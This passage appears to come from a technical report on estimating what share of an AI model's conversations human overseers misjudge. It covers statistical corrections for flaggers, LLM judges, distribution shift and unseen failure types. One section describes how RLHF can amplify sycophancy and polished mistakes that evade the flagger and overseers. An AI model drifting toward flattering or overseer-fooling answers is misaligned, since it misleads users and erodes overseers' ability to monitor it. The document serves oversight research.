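Planting faults, as researchers did in the Python experiment, is another way to get misjudged cases with little effort. It works only if the flagger catches planted faults at the same rate as natural ones. That is doubtful when the people who planted the faults and the people who built the flagger had the same idea of what a fault looks like.

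### Using scores instead of flags

So far every flag has counted the same, but most flaggers produce a score and flag a case when the score passes a threshold. Suppose the hypothetical flagger's flags come in two strengths.

| | Fraction of misjudged cases | Fraction of well-judged cases | Chance that a source case is misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong flag | 40% | 0.2% | 80% |
| Weak flag | 30% | 2.8% | 18% |
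| No flag | 30% | 97% | 0.6% |

Strong flags rarely fall on well-judged cases. If the developer applied the formula to strong flags alone, uncertainty in their false-flag rate would give a margin of 0.7 points with 1,000 audited well-judged cases, compared with 1.5 points for all flags. But this would discard some information from the weak flags.

Maximum likelihood uses all of the scores. It finds the value of α that makes the observed mix of scores most probable, assuming that misjudged and well-judged cases each have the same score distribution as before. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published the standard procedure in 2002. It starts with the source share, 2%, as its estimate of α. It then uses the current estimate to recalculate each conversation's chance of being misjudged, takes the average of these chances as the new estimate, and repeats. In the example, the estimate goes from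 2.0% to 2.4%, 2.6% and 2.8%, and converges to 3.0%. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, prove that the likelihood is concave, so the procedure can't settle on a solution that is only locally best.

With a flagger that only marks or doesn't mark, maximum likelihood gives the same answer as Rogan and Gladen's formula, unless the formula's answer is below 0 or above 1. Maximum likelihood's advantage comes from using finer scores. Garg, Wu and colleagues confirmed this in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020), with experiments on simulated data and small images. Given only the information in a confusion matrix, maximum likelihood did about as well as BBSE, but with the full scores its mean squared error was two to ten times lower.

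The full scores help only if they are *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that 18% of source cases with a score of 0.18 are misjudged. Neural networks often give overconfident scores. If the flagger gave weak flags a score of 0.30 instead of 0.18, the procedure's estimate would settle at 4.3% instead of 3.0%, and more traffic wouldn't correct it. Garg and colleagues divide the error into a part that shrinks as deployment data accumulate and a part due to miscalibration, which remains.

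Alexandari and colleagues propose two remedies. The first uses labelled source data to adjust the scores, with a method that can shift each category's scores up or down as well as stretch them. With two categories, this amounts to fitting a logistic curve. The second starts from the average source score instead of the share of labels. On its own, the second remedy would lower the estimate for the overconfident flagger from 4.3% to 3.4%.

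They compared the methods on CIFAR-10 and on retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease. The table gives the median squared error in the estimated ratios.

| | BBSE | Maximum likelihood, raw scores | Maximum likelihood, calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, large shift, 2,000 images | 0.0044 | 0.0105 | 0.0004 |
| CIFAR-10, small shift, 8,000 images | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.0005 |
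| Retinas, healthy share falls from 73% to 50%, 500 images | 1.84 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Retinas, healthy share rises from 73% to 90%, 1,500 images | 0.049 | 0.057 | 0.010 |

Calibrated maximum likelihood did far better than BBSE after large shifts in CIFAR-10, but only slightly better after small ones. In the third row, calibrating on 500 images slightly increased the error, so it could do the same for anyone with few audits. Each method's errors are much larger on the retinal photographs than on CIFAR-10.

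*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) describes a newer method that depends less on the classifier's exact scores, because only the most likely category has to be right. The method first counts the predicted categories of the cases the classifier is most confident about. It then goes through the other cases in order of confidence, using the current count to adjust each prediction before adding it. On CIFAR-10 with large shifts and 2,500 validation images, its mean squared error with well-calibrated scores was 0.0021, compared with 0.0032 for maximum likelihood and 0.0047 for a refined version of BBSE. With raw scores, the refined BBSE had the lowest error at 0.0053, compared with 0.0126 for the new method and 0.0141 for maximum likelihood.

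The method is poorly suited to rare cases with ambiguous signs. In the example, a conversation with a weak flag has an 18% chance of being misjudged in the source data and about a 25% chance in deployment, so its most likely category is always "well-judged". The final count could therefore never exceed the 1.4% of conversations with strong flags, although the true share is 3.0%.

*Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025) avoids needing calibrated scores by sorting them into eight bins. The method estimates how often misjudged and well-judged cases fall into each bin, then gives a range of plausible shares that reflects uncertainty in both the audits and the deployment data. When the researchers distorted a classifier's scores without changing their order, estimates from equally wide bins got worse, but estimates from bins with equal numbers of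 validation cases were unaffected. However, half the cases in those validation sets were positive. In a random source sample, the top bin would contain all of the flagged conversations and nearly twice as many unflagged ones, so a developer would need to oversample misjudged cases or draw the bins differently.

### Experiments with language models as judges

The tests of the correction that come closest to the developer's problem use language models to judge answers. Lee and colleagues estimated what fraction of a model's answers people would call correct. In their method, a language model judges a large set of answers, people label a smaller calibration set, and the correction removes the effect of the judge's errors. In simulations, the judge recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. With 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers, the corrected 95% intervals contained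 the true value close to 95% of the time. Intervals based on the judge's uncorrected verdicts almost never did, except at a few values of the true accuracy.

They also used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs, and the researchers used a random 10% of the human votes to correct its verdicts. Over 100 random splits, the corrected intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time for the six models tested. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which might be narrow enough to separate a strong model from a weak one but is far too wide to tell a misjudged share of 2% from one of 3%.

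The same paper compares the correction with having people label a random sample of test cases and ignoring the judge. If the judge is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers, that accuracy has to exceed 85% for the correction to have the lower variance at even one true share. For a share of 3%, it has to exceed 97%. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark. In the running example, the corrected estimate has about 2.6 times the variance of an estimate from the same number of direct audits. But the developer can reuse the calibration audits every month without auditing new traffic, as long as the flagger's two error rates stay the same.

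Those rates may not stay the same when the developer replaces the model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured Youden's J for two judges on exam answers by two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. One judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.40 for Gemma's mathematics answers and 0.52 for Qwen's. In biology the figures were 0.09 and 0.38. When Fiedler used one calibration set for both models, one comparison confidently favoured the wrong model. In simulations with a J of 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction was worse than no correction.

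A much smaller difference could mislead the developer in the running example. Suppose the flagger marks 5.0% of the current version's conversations and 5.4% of a new version's. With the old rates, the estimated misjudged share rises from 3.0% for the current version to 3.6% for the new one. But if the new version's style raises the false-flag rate from 3.0% to 3.5%, its true share is 2.9%.

### When human judgement is the thing being tested

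Lee and colleagues treat human judgement as the truth and test the language model against it, but estimating the misjudged share requires testing the human judgements themselves. If a developer used ordinary raters' verdicts as calibration labels, the correction would estimate what those raters would have said about all of the traffic. It would reproduce their shared mistakes, counting a wrong answer that nearly everyone approves as a good one.

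The developer therefore needs reference judgements for the calibration set and evidence of how overseers judge the same kinds of case. One overseer's disagreement with the reference isn't enough, because counting every such disagreement would estimate the total rate of wrong judgements instead of α.

Even small errors in the reference labels matter when misjudged cases are rare. Suppose an expert panel audits 1,000 random source cases and wrongly labels 1% of the well-judged ones as misjudged. The panel's misjudged group then contains about ten well-judged cases as well as the 20 that really are misjudged. The flagger marks few of the ten, so its hit rate appears to be 48% instead of 70%, and the estimate of α rises from 3.0% to 4.4%. The confidence interval doesn't allow for this error, because its formula treats the panel's labels as correct.

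## What happens when deployment brings new kinds of misjudged case?

The formula for α works only while the flagger's hit rate and false-flag rate stay the same. New kinds of conversation can change either rate, and the estimate can then be badly wrong without anything looking unusual.

### Two wrong estimates

Suppose that 2% of the hypothetical assistant's traffic is still the old kind of misjudged case, which the flagger catches 70% of the time. Another 5% is a new kind, perhaps legal answers that cite real judgments but misstate what the court decided, and the flagger catches only one in ten of these. The other 93% is well-judged, with the usual false-flag rate of 3%. The fraction of conversations that the flagger marks is

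0.02 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.93 × 0.03 = 0.0469.

The formula turns this into an estimate of (0.0469 − 0.03)/0.67, or 2.5%, but the true share is 7%. With 1,000 audited source cases, the 95% interval runs from 0.8% to 4.3%. The interval falls well short of 7% because it accounts only for sampling error.

The estimate can also be too high. Suppose that α stays at 2% but a fifth of the traffic now comes from people practising a foreign language. Overseers judge these conversations well, but the flagger finds them odd and marks 10% of them. The flagged fraction is then

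0.02 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.78 × 0.03 = 0.0574,

and the estimate is 4.1%. Under label shift, the change in α is easier to measure than its level, but here the change is wrong too. The formula gives a rise of 2.1 points when there was none.

Both errors follow from one expression. If a new group makes up a fraction s of traffic and the flagger marks a fraction f of it, the group adds

s × (f − φ)/(τ − φ)

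to the estimate. Whether overseers misjudge the group doesn't come into it. Each percentage point of the new legal mistakes adds only about 0.1 points. If the flagger never caught them, each point would subtract 0.04, and the estimate would fall from 2.0% to 1.8% while the true share rose to 7%.

### Why more traffic doesn't help

If overseers instead judged all the legal answers correctly, which make up 5% of traffic, α would be 2% instead of 7%. The conversations would still have the same topics, lengths and flags, so anything the developer computes from unlabelled traffic would be the same in both cases.

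Finer scores can sometimes show that label shift has failed. The flagger in the previous section gave strong flags to 40% of misjudged cases and 0.2% of well-judged ones, and weak flags to 30% and 2.8%. If the language learners' conversations get only weak flags, the strong flags imply an α of 1.9% and the weak ones imply 7.3%. No single α fits both, so the developer would know that something besides α had changed. But if those conversations got strong flags 4.4% of the time and weak flags 5.6% of the time, both kinds of flag would imply an α of 4.1%. A bad fit is therefore a reason to distrust the estimate, but a good fit is only weak evidence for it, and neither shows whether overseers misjudge the new conversations.

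When cases are only recorded as flagged or unflagged, even this check is unavailable, because some value of α fits any flagged fraction between 3% and 70%. Similarly, González and colleagues see no general way to reliably identify the type of shift in real applications.

### New users, new tasks and new overseers

The hit rate can change even if every kind of misjudged case was already in the source data. Suppose two-thirds of misjudged source cases are faulty code, which the flagger catches 90% of the time, and one-third are faulty summaries, which it catches 30% of the time. The overall hit rate is then 70%, as before. If new users ask for many more summaries and the number of faulty summaries quadruples, α rises from 2% to 4%. The estimate rises only to 2.8%, because the overall hit rate has fallen to 50%.

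González and colleagues call this local covariate shift, and give the example of marine biologists who count plankton in broad groups. When one species in a group multiplies, the group starts to look different. The researchers point out that counting each species separately would reduce the problem to label shift. A developer could likewise estimate a share for each kind of mistake, using a classifier that tells the kinds apart. This needs enough audited cases of every kind, but a random source sample of 1,000 contains only about seven faulty summaries. The method also can't help with a kind of mistake that nobody has found yet.

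Changes in the overseers don't affect the flags, so they don't affect the estimate. If the developer tells raters to open every citation and they then correctly judge half of the cases they used to misjudge, α falls to 1% but the estimate stays at 2%. The reference judgement can change too. If a tax rule changes and raters keep approving answers based on the old one, answers they used to judge correctly become misjudged cases. González and colleagues know of no quantification method (a method for estimating the share of a class) designed for concept shift. They think any remedy would require outside information about the change, possibly from new labels.

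### Training towards what overseers approve

The developer's own training can also change the misjudged share. Gaikwad has an identity that is meant to explain how. Let μ be the distribution of contexts, s(x) a proxy score for context x, and H(x) equal to 1 inside the biased region and 0 outside it. Now make high-scoring contexts more common by giving each one the weight e^(λs(x)), where λ stands for the strength of optimisation. The region's share becomes

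ρ(λ) = E[H e^(λs)] / E[e^(λs)],

with both averages taken over μ. Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives

d log ρ/dλ = E[H s e^(λs)] / E[H e^(λs)] − E[s e^(λs)] / E[e^(λs)].

The first fraction is the average score inside the region after reweighting, and the second is the average score over all contexts. Their difference equals the covariance of H and s, divided by ρ. Multiplying through by ρ gives

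dρ/dλ = Cov(H, s) = ρ(1 − ρ) × (average score inside − average score outside).

The region's share therefore grows whenever its contexts score higher than the rest. A share that starts at 2% rises to 3.3% at λ = 1 and 5.3% at λ = 2 if the gap in scores stays at 0.5.

The mathematics is right, but it describes a change in the contexts that occur. Training a model on approval changes its responses, not the questions people ask. The identity would apply if a developer selected training prompts by score, or if users brought more of the tasks on which the assistant seemed to do well.

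Gaikwad also argues that the covariance is positive when the score inherits the raters' bias, and that this explains an "observed increase" in the region's share. The paper has no results that show such an increase. The score is the predicted advantage of one action over another, so swapping the two actions' names would reverse the covariance's sign without changing anything about the raters.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a similar result for responses. For the standard RLHF objective, the ideal solution multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr) and rescales, where r is the reward and a larger β means stronger optimisation. Suppose that a fraction p of the original model's responses to a prompt have some property. Training then changes that fraction by

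p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z,

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over responses with the property, m₀ is the average over the others, and Z is the average over all responses. Shapira and colleagues are interested in agreement with a user's false belief, but the theorem covers any property of a response, including being one that overseers would misjudge.

When optimisation is weak, the direction of the change depends only on which group has the higher average reward. Strong optimisation can reverse it, because rare responses with very high rewards start to dominate. Suppose that 10% of responses to a prompt are misjudged, that 95% of these have a reward of −0.2 and 5% a reward of 3, and that all other responses have a reward of 0. The misjudged responses have an average reward of −0.04, so their share falls very slightly at β = 0.1. At β = 1 it rises to 16.5%, although a developer who compared only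 average rewards would expect a fall.

Shapira and colleagues also report that, in computational experiments, such reward gaps were common and behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried. These results support the mechanism for sycophancy, but not necessarily for other kinds of misjudged response.

The same reweighting could also lower the flagger's hit rate. Suppose every prompt has the same mix of possible responses, and 2% of them are misjudged. The flagger misses 30% of these misjudged responses. The missed ones are more polished and have a reward of 1, while all other responses have a reward of 0. At β = 1, α rises from 2% to 3.0%. The hit rate falls from 70% to 46% because the polished mistakes have become more common. The flagger now marks 4.30% of conversations instead of 4.34%, so the formula, which still uses the 70% hit rate, gives an estimate of 1.9% for α, slightly lower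 than before the reweighting.

### Quantification methods under different shifts

González and colleagues tested how such methods cope when the data change in different ways. They used Amazon reviews of books and electronics, and the task was to estimate what share of a sample was positive. A simple classifier learned from 5,000 labelled reviews, and each test sample had 500. The researchers compared six methods:

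- counting the reviews that the classifier marks as positive;
- correcting that count with the hit rate and false-flag rate, which is the formula used here;
- averaging the classifier's probabilities;
- correcting that average in the same way;
- matching the histogram of scores to a mixture of the positive and negative histograms;
- the maximum-likelihood procedure of Saerens and colleagues.

The table gives the average error of four of these methods, in percentage points, when half of the training reviews were positive.

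| Change between training and test | Raw count | Corrected count | Average probability | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Positive share rises to 75% | 6.8 | 1.9 | 9.8 | 1.5 |
| All electronics to all books | 10.7 | 14.7 | 6.5 | 20.0 |
| Books gain 50 points of the mix, and positive share rises to 75% | 9.3 | 3.8 | 11.3 | 3.1 |
| All electronics to all books, and positive share rises to 75% | 23.1 | 22.5 | 21.3 | 23.6 |

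The corrections worked very well under label shift alone. When the product category changed completely and the positive share stayed the same, they made the estimates less accurate, and maximum likelihood went from the best method to the worst. The partial change in the fourth row reduced accuracy much less. A developer whose traffic changes gradually should therefore expect smaller errors than those in the extreme rows, though an error of three points is still larger than the hypothetical assistant's whole misjudged share.

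The experiment closest to the missed legal mistakes changed only one subgroup. Two-thirds of the positive training reviews were about books, and the researchers varied the positive share of the test samples from 25% to 75% by adding or removing only positive book reviews. All the methods that correct for label shift tended to do worse than under a plain label shift of the same size. The raw count and the average probability happened to do slightly better than before, but this was luck. When positive book reviews were scarce, for example, the remaining positive reviews were mostly about electronics, which the classifier recognised less often, and this partly cancelled the two methods' tendency to overestimate.

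To simulate concept shift, González and colleagues changed how many stars a review needed to count as positive. If every review above one star is positive in training but only five-star reviews are positive in testing, the true share of positives drops from 80% to 20%, although the reviews are the same. A previously perfect method would still estimate 80%. Every method's error grew as the difference between the two definitions increased.

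The experiments also suggest that rare classes can make the corrected count inaccurate even under label shift. Its errors were sometimes unusually large when only 2% of the training reviews were positive or only 2% negative. In 46 of its 100 worst results, the hit rate and false-flag rate were less than five percentage points apart.

### Several shifts at once

In deployment, users, products and data pipelines may all change in the same month. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied the related problem of estimating a model's current performance before labels arrive. One of their examples is a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. If its records show less listening, people may really be listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. Or the subscribers may not have changed at all,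 and a pipeline fault has replaced their activity with zeros.

They compared two methods that each assume one of these explanations. Importance weighting gives more weight to labelled source cases that resemble current ones. It assumes that cases with the same recorded features have the same chance of each outcome. Optimal transport matches current cases to source cases and gives them the source cases' labels. It assumes that the records have changed but the outcomes haven't. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure of accuracy that ranges from 0 to 1.

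| What changed | Assuming unchanged performance | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Data pipeline | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate only when its assumption held. When neither assumption held, assuming that performance had stayed the same was more accurate than either method.

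They address this by using the pipeline's logs, which might record that a database join failed for half of the rows. They reproduce the fault on labelled source data, then reweight the result using features that the fault didn't affect. Across three kinds of simulated fault and several tabular datasets, this combination had the lowest error in 27 of 30 comparisons. Conditions were favourable because the researchers introduced the faults themselves and assumed that the monitoring system identified them all correctly. In a separate test with four simultaneous faults, the average error grew as the system identified fewer of them.

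A developer could apply the idea by recording the model version, the product and the rating guidelines for each case. If a new version of the assistant started adding a disclaimer to every answer, the developer could add it to audited source answers and measure the flagger's new false-flag rate. But the method can only reproduce changes that someone has recorded or that show up in the features used for weighting. In a twelve-week illustration with the music subscribers, it missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the proportion of subscribers leaving nearly doubled from the week before. The drop was in the original data and was unrelated to the faults the researchers had added, but they did not establish its cause.

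### Do error profiles carry over?

Some evidence suggests that what is learned about an evaluator's mistakes on one set of cases can still hold on another. *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) had GPT-5-mini judge whether individual steps in mathematical solutions were sound. Compared with human labels, the model was too strict. The method summarises the model's errors in a few sentences, adds this summary to the instructions and asks the model to grade again.

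To test whether a profile becomes outdated, they built one from 636 steps in the first half of solutions and used it to regrade 1,000 steps from the second half. Accuracy rose from 71.2% to 78.8%. A profile built from steps throughout the solutions raised it to 79.1%, only 0.3 points higher. In another test, a profile built from half of the problems worked as well on unseen problems as the full profile did, with 83.6% accuracy against 83.3%.

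This offers only limited reassurance about α, because the advice to be less strict carried over but the error rates changed greatly. In the first fifth of solutions, GPT-5-mini overestimated the share of sound steps by 2.7 points. In the last fifth, it called 59.9% of steps sound when the true figure was 92.1%. A developer who corrected the last fifth using the bias from the first would get 57%, which is further from the true figure than the uncorrected estimate. Even after regrading, both profiles left the estimated share of sound steps in the second half about nine points too low.

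The result for unseen problems is more encouraging, since it suggests that a profile can transfer between cases of the same sort. But the profile corrects only how strict the evaluator is. Murugaboopathy and colleagues found no clear improvement in the evaluator's ability to tell sound steps from unsound ones when the two were equally common, and the formula for α depends on how well the flagger separates the two kinds of case. Fiedler found that a judge's error rates differ between two models' answers, which is closer to the developer's situation and suggests that a profile may not transfer.

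### Assuming covariate shift instead

Covariate shift may be the more natural assumption for misjudgement, and it would let the developer use audited source cases without knowing the hit rate or false-flag rate. Suppose that 10% of source conversations are about tax and overseers misjudge 8% of them, while they misjudge 1.33% of the rest, which gives the usual 2%. If tax questions grow to 30% of traffic and both rates stay the same, then

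α = 0.30 × 8% + 0.70 × 1.33% = 3.3%.

The developer only needs to count topics in deployment. With 1,000 audited source cases, the margin of error is about 1.7 points, similar to that of the label-shift estimate.

With many features, a calibrated classifier can replace the table of topics, and the estimate is the average of its probabilities over deployment traffic. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, notes that this works under covariate shift if the probabilities are well calibrated. However, they must be calibrated for the deployment data. Moreo also proves that a perfect method for calibrating a classifier on new data could be used to find the class shares, and vice versa. Calibrating on live traffic is therefore no easier, in principle, than finding α itself.

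Applying covariate shift to the flags alone hardly changes the estimate. In the source data, 32% of flagged cases and 0.6% of unflagged ones are misjudged. If those percentages hold in deployment, the estimates are as follows.

| Situation | True share | Label-shift estimate | Covariate-shift estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift from 2% to 3% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| New legal mistakes | 7.0% | 2.5% | 2.1% |
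| Language learners | 2.0% | 4.1% | 2.4% |

The covariate-shift estimate is more accurate for the language learners because it changes less when flags rise, but this also makes it miss most real increases. The true share can also fall outside the range between the two estimates, as it does for the legal mistakes, where both estimates are less than half of the true share.

González and colleagues recommend averaging probabilities only when the class share is not expected to change much. Their evidence for that limit is weaker than it seems, because their test mixed covariate shift with label shift. They changed the positive share by picking more positive or negative reviews within each product category, which also changes the chance that a review with given words is positive. In the tax example, the share rises only because the mix of topics changes, and the covariate-shift calculation gives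 the correct share.

The calculation needs source cases of every kind that occurs in deployment. If nobody has audited any legal answers, the developer has no misjudgement rate for legal answers to carry over. The developer also couldn't work out how far the rate had changed, because *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the existing measure of concept shift is ill-defined, and impossible to estimate, when the source and deployment data cover different kinds of case.

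## How much traffic lies outside anything overseers have judged?

Even without a misjudgement rate for legal answers, a developer can estimate the novel share, s, which is the share of their traffic made up of kinds of conversation that nobody has audited. It is easier to estimate than α because it depends on which conversations occur, not on whether overseers judge them correctly. For the same reason, s can only put limits on α, and those limits are narrow only when s is small.

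### Types seen only once

Suppose a developer has ten judged conversations: three about recipes, two about tax, two about Python errors, and one each about a poem, a visa and a contract. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next conversation will be of an unseen type is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the sample size, which gives 3/10, or 30%.

This works because each conversation can be treated as a new one and checked against the other nine. Only the poem, the visa and the contract are of types that don't occur among the others, so the estimate is three in ten. The estimate is slightly too high on average because it measures what nine conversations leave unseen instead of ten, but the excess is at most 1/n for a sample of n.

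In *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, McAllester and Schapire recount how Alan Turing came to the problem while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher. Operators chose three-letter sequences from a book and tended to reuse some entries, such as one at the top of a page where the binding was creased. Turing wanted to know how likely it was that they had used the current entry before.

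The method has a guarantee that holds for any mix of types, as long as the cases are independent. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a version with explicit constants. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is no more than

1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/δ)/n).

For 1,000 conversations and 95% confidence, this comes to 16 percentage points. If 40 types appeared once each, the estimate would be 4%, but we could guarantee only that the true figure is below about 20%. Typical errors are much smaller. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the mean squared error is about 0.61/n in the worst case, which makes the root-mean-square error at most 2.5 points here. That bound is still more than half of the 4% estimate. When the unseen share is small, no estimator can guarantee a small relative error for every distribution, according to *Concentration inequalities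 in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014).

The estimate depends heavily on conversations being independent. If every user had two conversations about the same unusual topic, no type would appear just once and the estimate would be zero.

The estimate also describes only the traffic the sample came from. When applied to the source data, it covers what the sample missed at the time, but not language learners who arrived later. A developer who already has deployment traffic can measure novelty more directly by sorting the new conversations into types and counting those whose type never occurs in the source data. Good–Turing is more useful before release, when the developer has only a sample from a trial.

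### Unseen kinds of failure

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) adapt the idea to deciding when to stop testing. They put an upper limit on the chance that the next session with an AI agent will contain a kind of failure that testers haven't yet seen. The limit is anytime-valid and is derived from bets like those used to detect a rise in flags. The gambler bets that the chance is below some value, and loses money whenever a new kind of failure appears. The chance can only fall as testers find more kinds, so early results remain useful even though it keeps changing.

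The researchers tried the method on 4,961 real sessions with coding agents. A language model found failures in 738 of them (14.9%), and the researchers grouped these failures into 538 types. When they drew sessions at random from all 4,961, they needed 3,045 on average to certify that the chance of an unseen type of failure was below 10%. A standard Good–Turing limit adds a fixed margin of about nine percentage points at that sample size, so it could have certified this only if almost no type of failure had appeared exactly once.

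The 738 failures fall into 538 types, so at least 338 of the types must contain only one session each. After 3,000 draws, therefore, at least a quarter of failures would, on average, still be of a kind not yet seen. If misjudged cases are this varied, a flagger trained on the known kinds will keep receiving cases of unknown kinds.

A developer could use the same method to count misjudged cases instead of failures, but someone would first have to recognise them. Li and colleagues require every true failure to have some chance of a ground-truth audit. Otherwise, a labeller could systematically miss a kind of failure, and the limit would not cover it. If the test tasks differ from deployment traffic, the developer also needs to know how much more or less likely each task is in deployment.

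### The answer depends on how finely one draws the types

In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extend the question from types with no examples to types with too few. They define blind-spot mass as the share of deployment cases whose type has fewer than a chosen number of examples in the data. With that number set at five, they report a blind-spot mass of about 95% for two very different datasets: 1,674 short recordings from wearable motion sensors and 275 hospital admissions. They take the match as evidence that such gaps are a general property of machine learning in deployment.

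The choice of types seems a better explanation. The sensor recordings cover 12 activities, and the paper gives counts for five of them, such as walking and climbing stairs. Each of the five has at least 122 recordings, so if each activity is one type, all five are well above the threshold. The 95% appears only after the researchers split the activities into narrow bands of sensor tilt and movement intensity. On a public dataset, two coarser splits of this sort raised the number of types from 14 to 44 and then to 78, and the blind-spot mass rose each time even though the recordings were the same.

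For the hospital data, a type is the first four digits of the main diagnosis code. The figure of 94.9% means that only 14 of the 275 admissions had a code that occurred at least five times, so at most two codes were that common. Broader groups of diagnoses would give a lower figure.

Although the paper presents its measure as a Good–Turing method, its results use "plug-in" probabilities, which means that they take each type's share of the sample as its true probability. A type with no examples then has a probability of zero, so the estimated unseen share is zero by construction. McAllester and Schapire analyse the proper estimate. The types seen exactly k times have a combined probability of about

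(k + 1)/(n − k) × (number of types seen k + 1 times).

Adding this up for k from 0 to 4 gives almost exactly the share of the sample in types with one to five examples. Pal and colleagues count the types with one to four, so at a threshold of five the correction can only raise the 95%, and by at most five points. The correction matters much more at a threshold of one, where it replaces zero with the Good–Turing estimate.

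Conversations have no natural list of types, but a program can represent each one as a point, with similar conversations close together. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) then uses as its estimate the share of sample points that are further than some distance r from every other sample point. The same difficulty remains because the developer has to choose r, and the share of conversations counted as new falls from nearly all to none as r increases.

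The choice of types can depend on their purpose. Li and colleagues told their language model to group two failures together if the same concrete fix would prevent both. For α, a sensible type would contain cases on which overseers err at about the same rate, because a developer could then apply the rate from audited cases to the rest of the type. But finding such types requires the audits the developer was hoping to avoid.

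### Old traffic plus something new

Mixture proportion estimation doesn't need a threshold for rarity. It treats deployment traffic as a mixture of an unknown new part and familiar traffic with the same composition as the source data. Suppose the topics in the traffic are as follows.

| | Source | Deployment | Deployment ÷ source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 50% | 40% | 0.8 |
| Homework | 40% | 32% | 0.8 |
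| Tax | 10% | 13% | 1.3 |
| Legal | 0% | 15% | – |

Traffic with the source composition can make up at most 80% of deployment, because a larger share would require more recipe conversations than deployment contains. The new part is therefore at least 20%, consisting of the legal conversations and five percentage points of tax conversations. In general, the largest possible familiar share is the smallest ratio in the last column.

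But the new part could be larger. Half of the traffic might come from new users, who also ask about recipes and homework, and the table would look the same. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) make this point in general in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*. Even with unlimited data, one can count any amount of the familiar-looking traffic as new, including all of it.

They resolve this by assuming that no portion of the new part has the same distribution as the familiar traffic, a condition later work calls irreducibility. If the new users in the table never ask about recipes, the assumption holds and the recipe ratio gives the familiar share exactly. The new and familiar parts may still overlap. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives the example of two bell curves with different centres, which satisfy the assumption if the familiar curve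 is at least as wide as the new one.

When irreducibility fails, the estimate of new traffic is too low, and we can't tell from the data whether this has happened. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) describes how the true familiar share relates to the largest possible one. If 30% of traffic is new, but a third of that is indistinguishable from familiar traffic, the method counts that third as familiar and estimates that 20% is new.

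In practice a developer can get the lower limit from any detector that marks cases as new. Blanchard and colleagues show that

s ≥ 1 − (share of deployment left unmarked)/(share of source left unmarked).

If a detector marks 1% of source conversations and 11% of deployment conversations, then at least 1 − 0.89/0.99, or 10.1%, of deployment traffic is new, before allowing for chance. Comparing rates can reveal new traffic that looks ordinary case by case. For example, one new conversation that resembles a recipe request goes unnoticed, but thousands of them make such requests more common than they were in the source.

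Blanchard and colleagues prove that, unless the cases come from a finite list of types, no method can guarantee a useful matching upper limit for every distribution, even under irreducibility. For any sample size, the new traffic can be too similar to the old for the sample to separate them.

### When the familiar traffic changes too

All of this depends on familiar traffic keeping the same composition, which is a strong assumption. When the school term raised homework from 50% to 80% of conversations, recipes fell from 50% to 20%. The smallest ratio of later share to earlier share is 0.4, for recipes, so the calculation gives a lower bound of 60% new traffic when none of it is new.

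*Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (2022) relaxes the assumption by allowing both label shift among the known classes and the appearance of one new class. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) works under the same conditions. If recipes and homework are the known classes, and each includes some conversations that no other class produces, the developer can estimate each share separately. In the example, the shares are 20% and 80%, so the estimated share of the new class is zero.

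The content of a class can also change, for instance when homework moves from algebra to essays. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (Chaudhari, Wald and Saria, 2025) proves that the earlier condition is then insufficient. For any method, some distributions meet the condition and yet the method does no better than chance on them. The paper instead assumes that some classifier can perfectly separate the new class from the known ones, and that every familiar kind of deployment case also occurs in the source data. Under these assumptions, the novel share in the table is the legal conversations, at 15%, and the growth in tax is only a change in the mix.

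Their method outperformed existing ones on images and product reviews, particularly when the new class was small. In one example, the known classes were indoor scenes of shops and workplaces, and the new class was outdoor scenes such as mountains. New topics in an assistant's traffic may be almost as easy to separate. A new kind of mistake on an old topic is likely to be harder to separate, because a wrong answer that overseers accept probably looks much like a right one.

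### Importance weighting

Where the source data do include a kind of conversation, a developer can correct for its changed frequency. Importance weighting gives each audited source case the weight

w(x) = p_deployment(x)/p_source(x)

and takes the weighted average. The covariate-shift calculation for tax questions was a simple case. They grew from 10% to 30% of traffic, so each audited tax case counts three times and each of the others 0.78 times.

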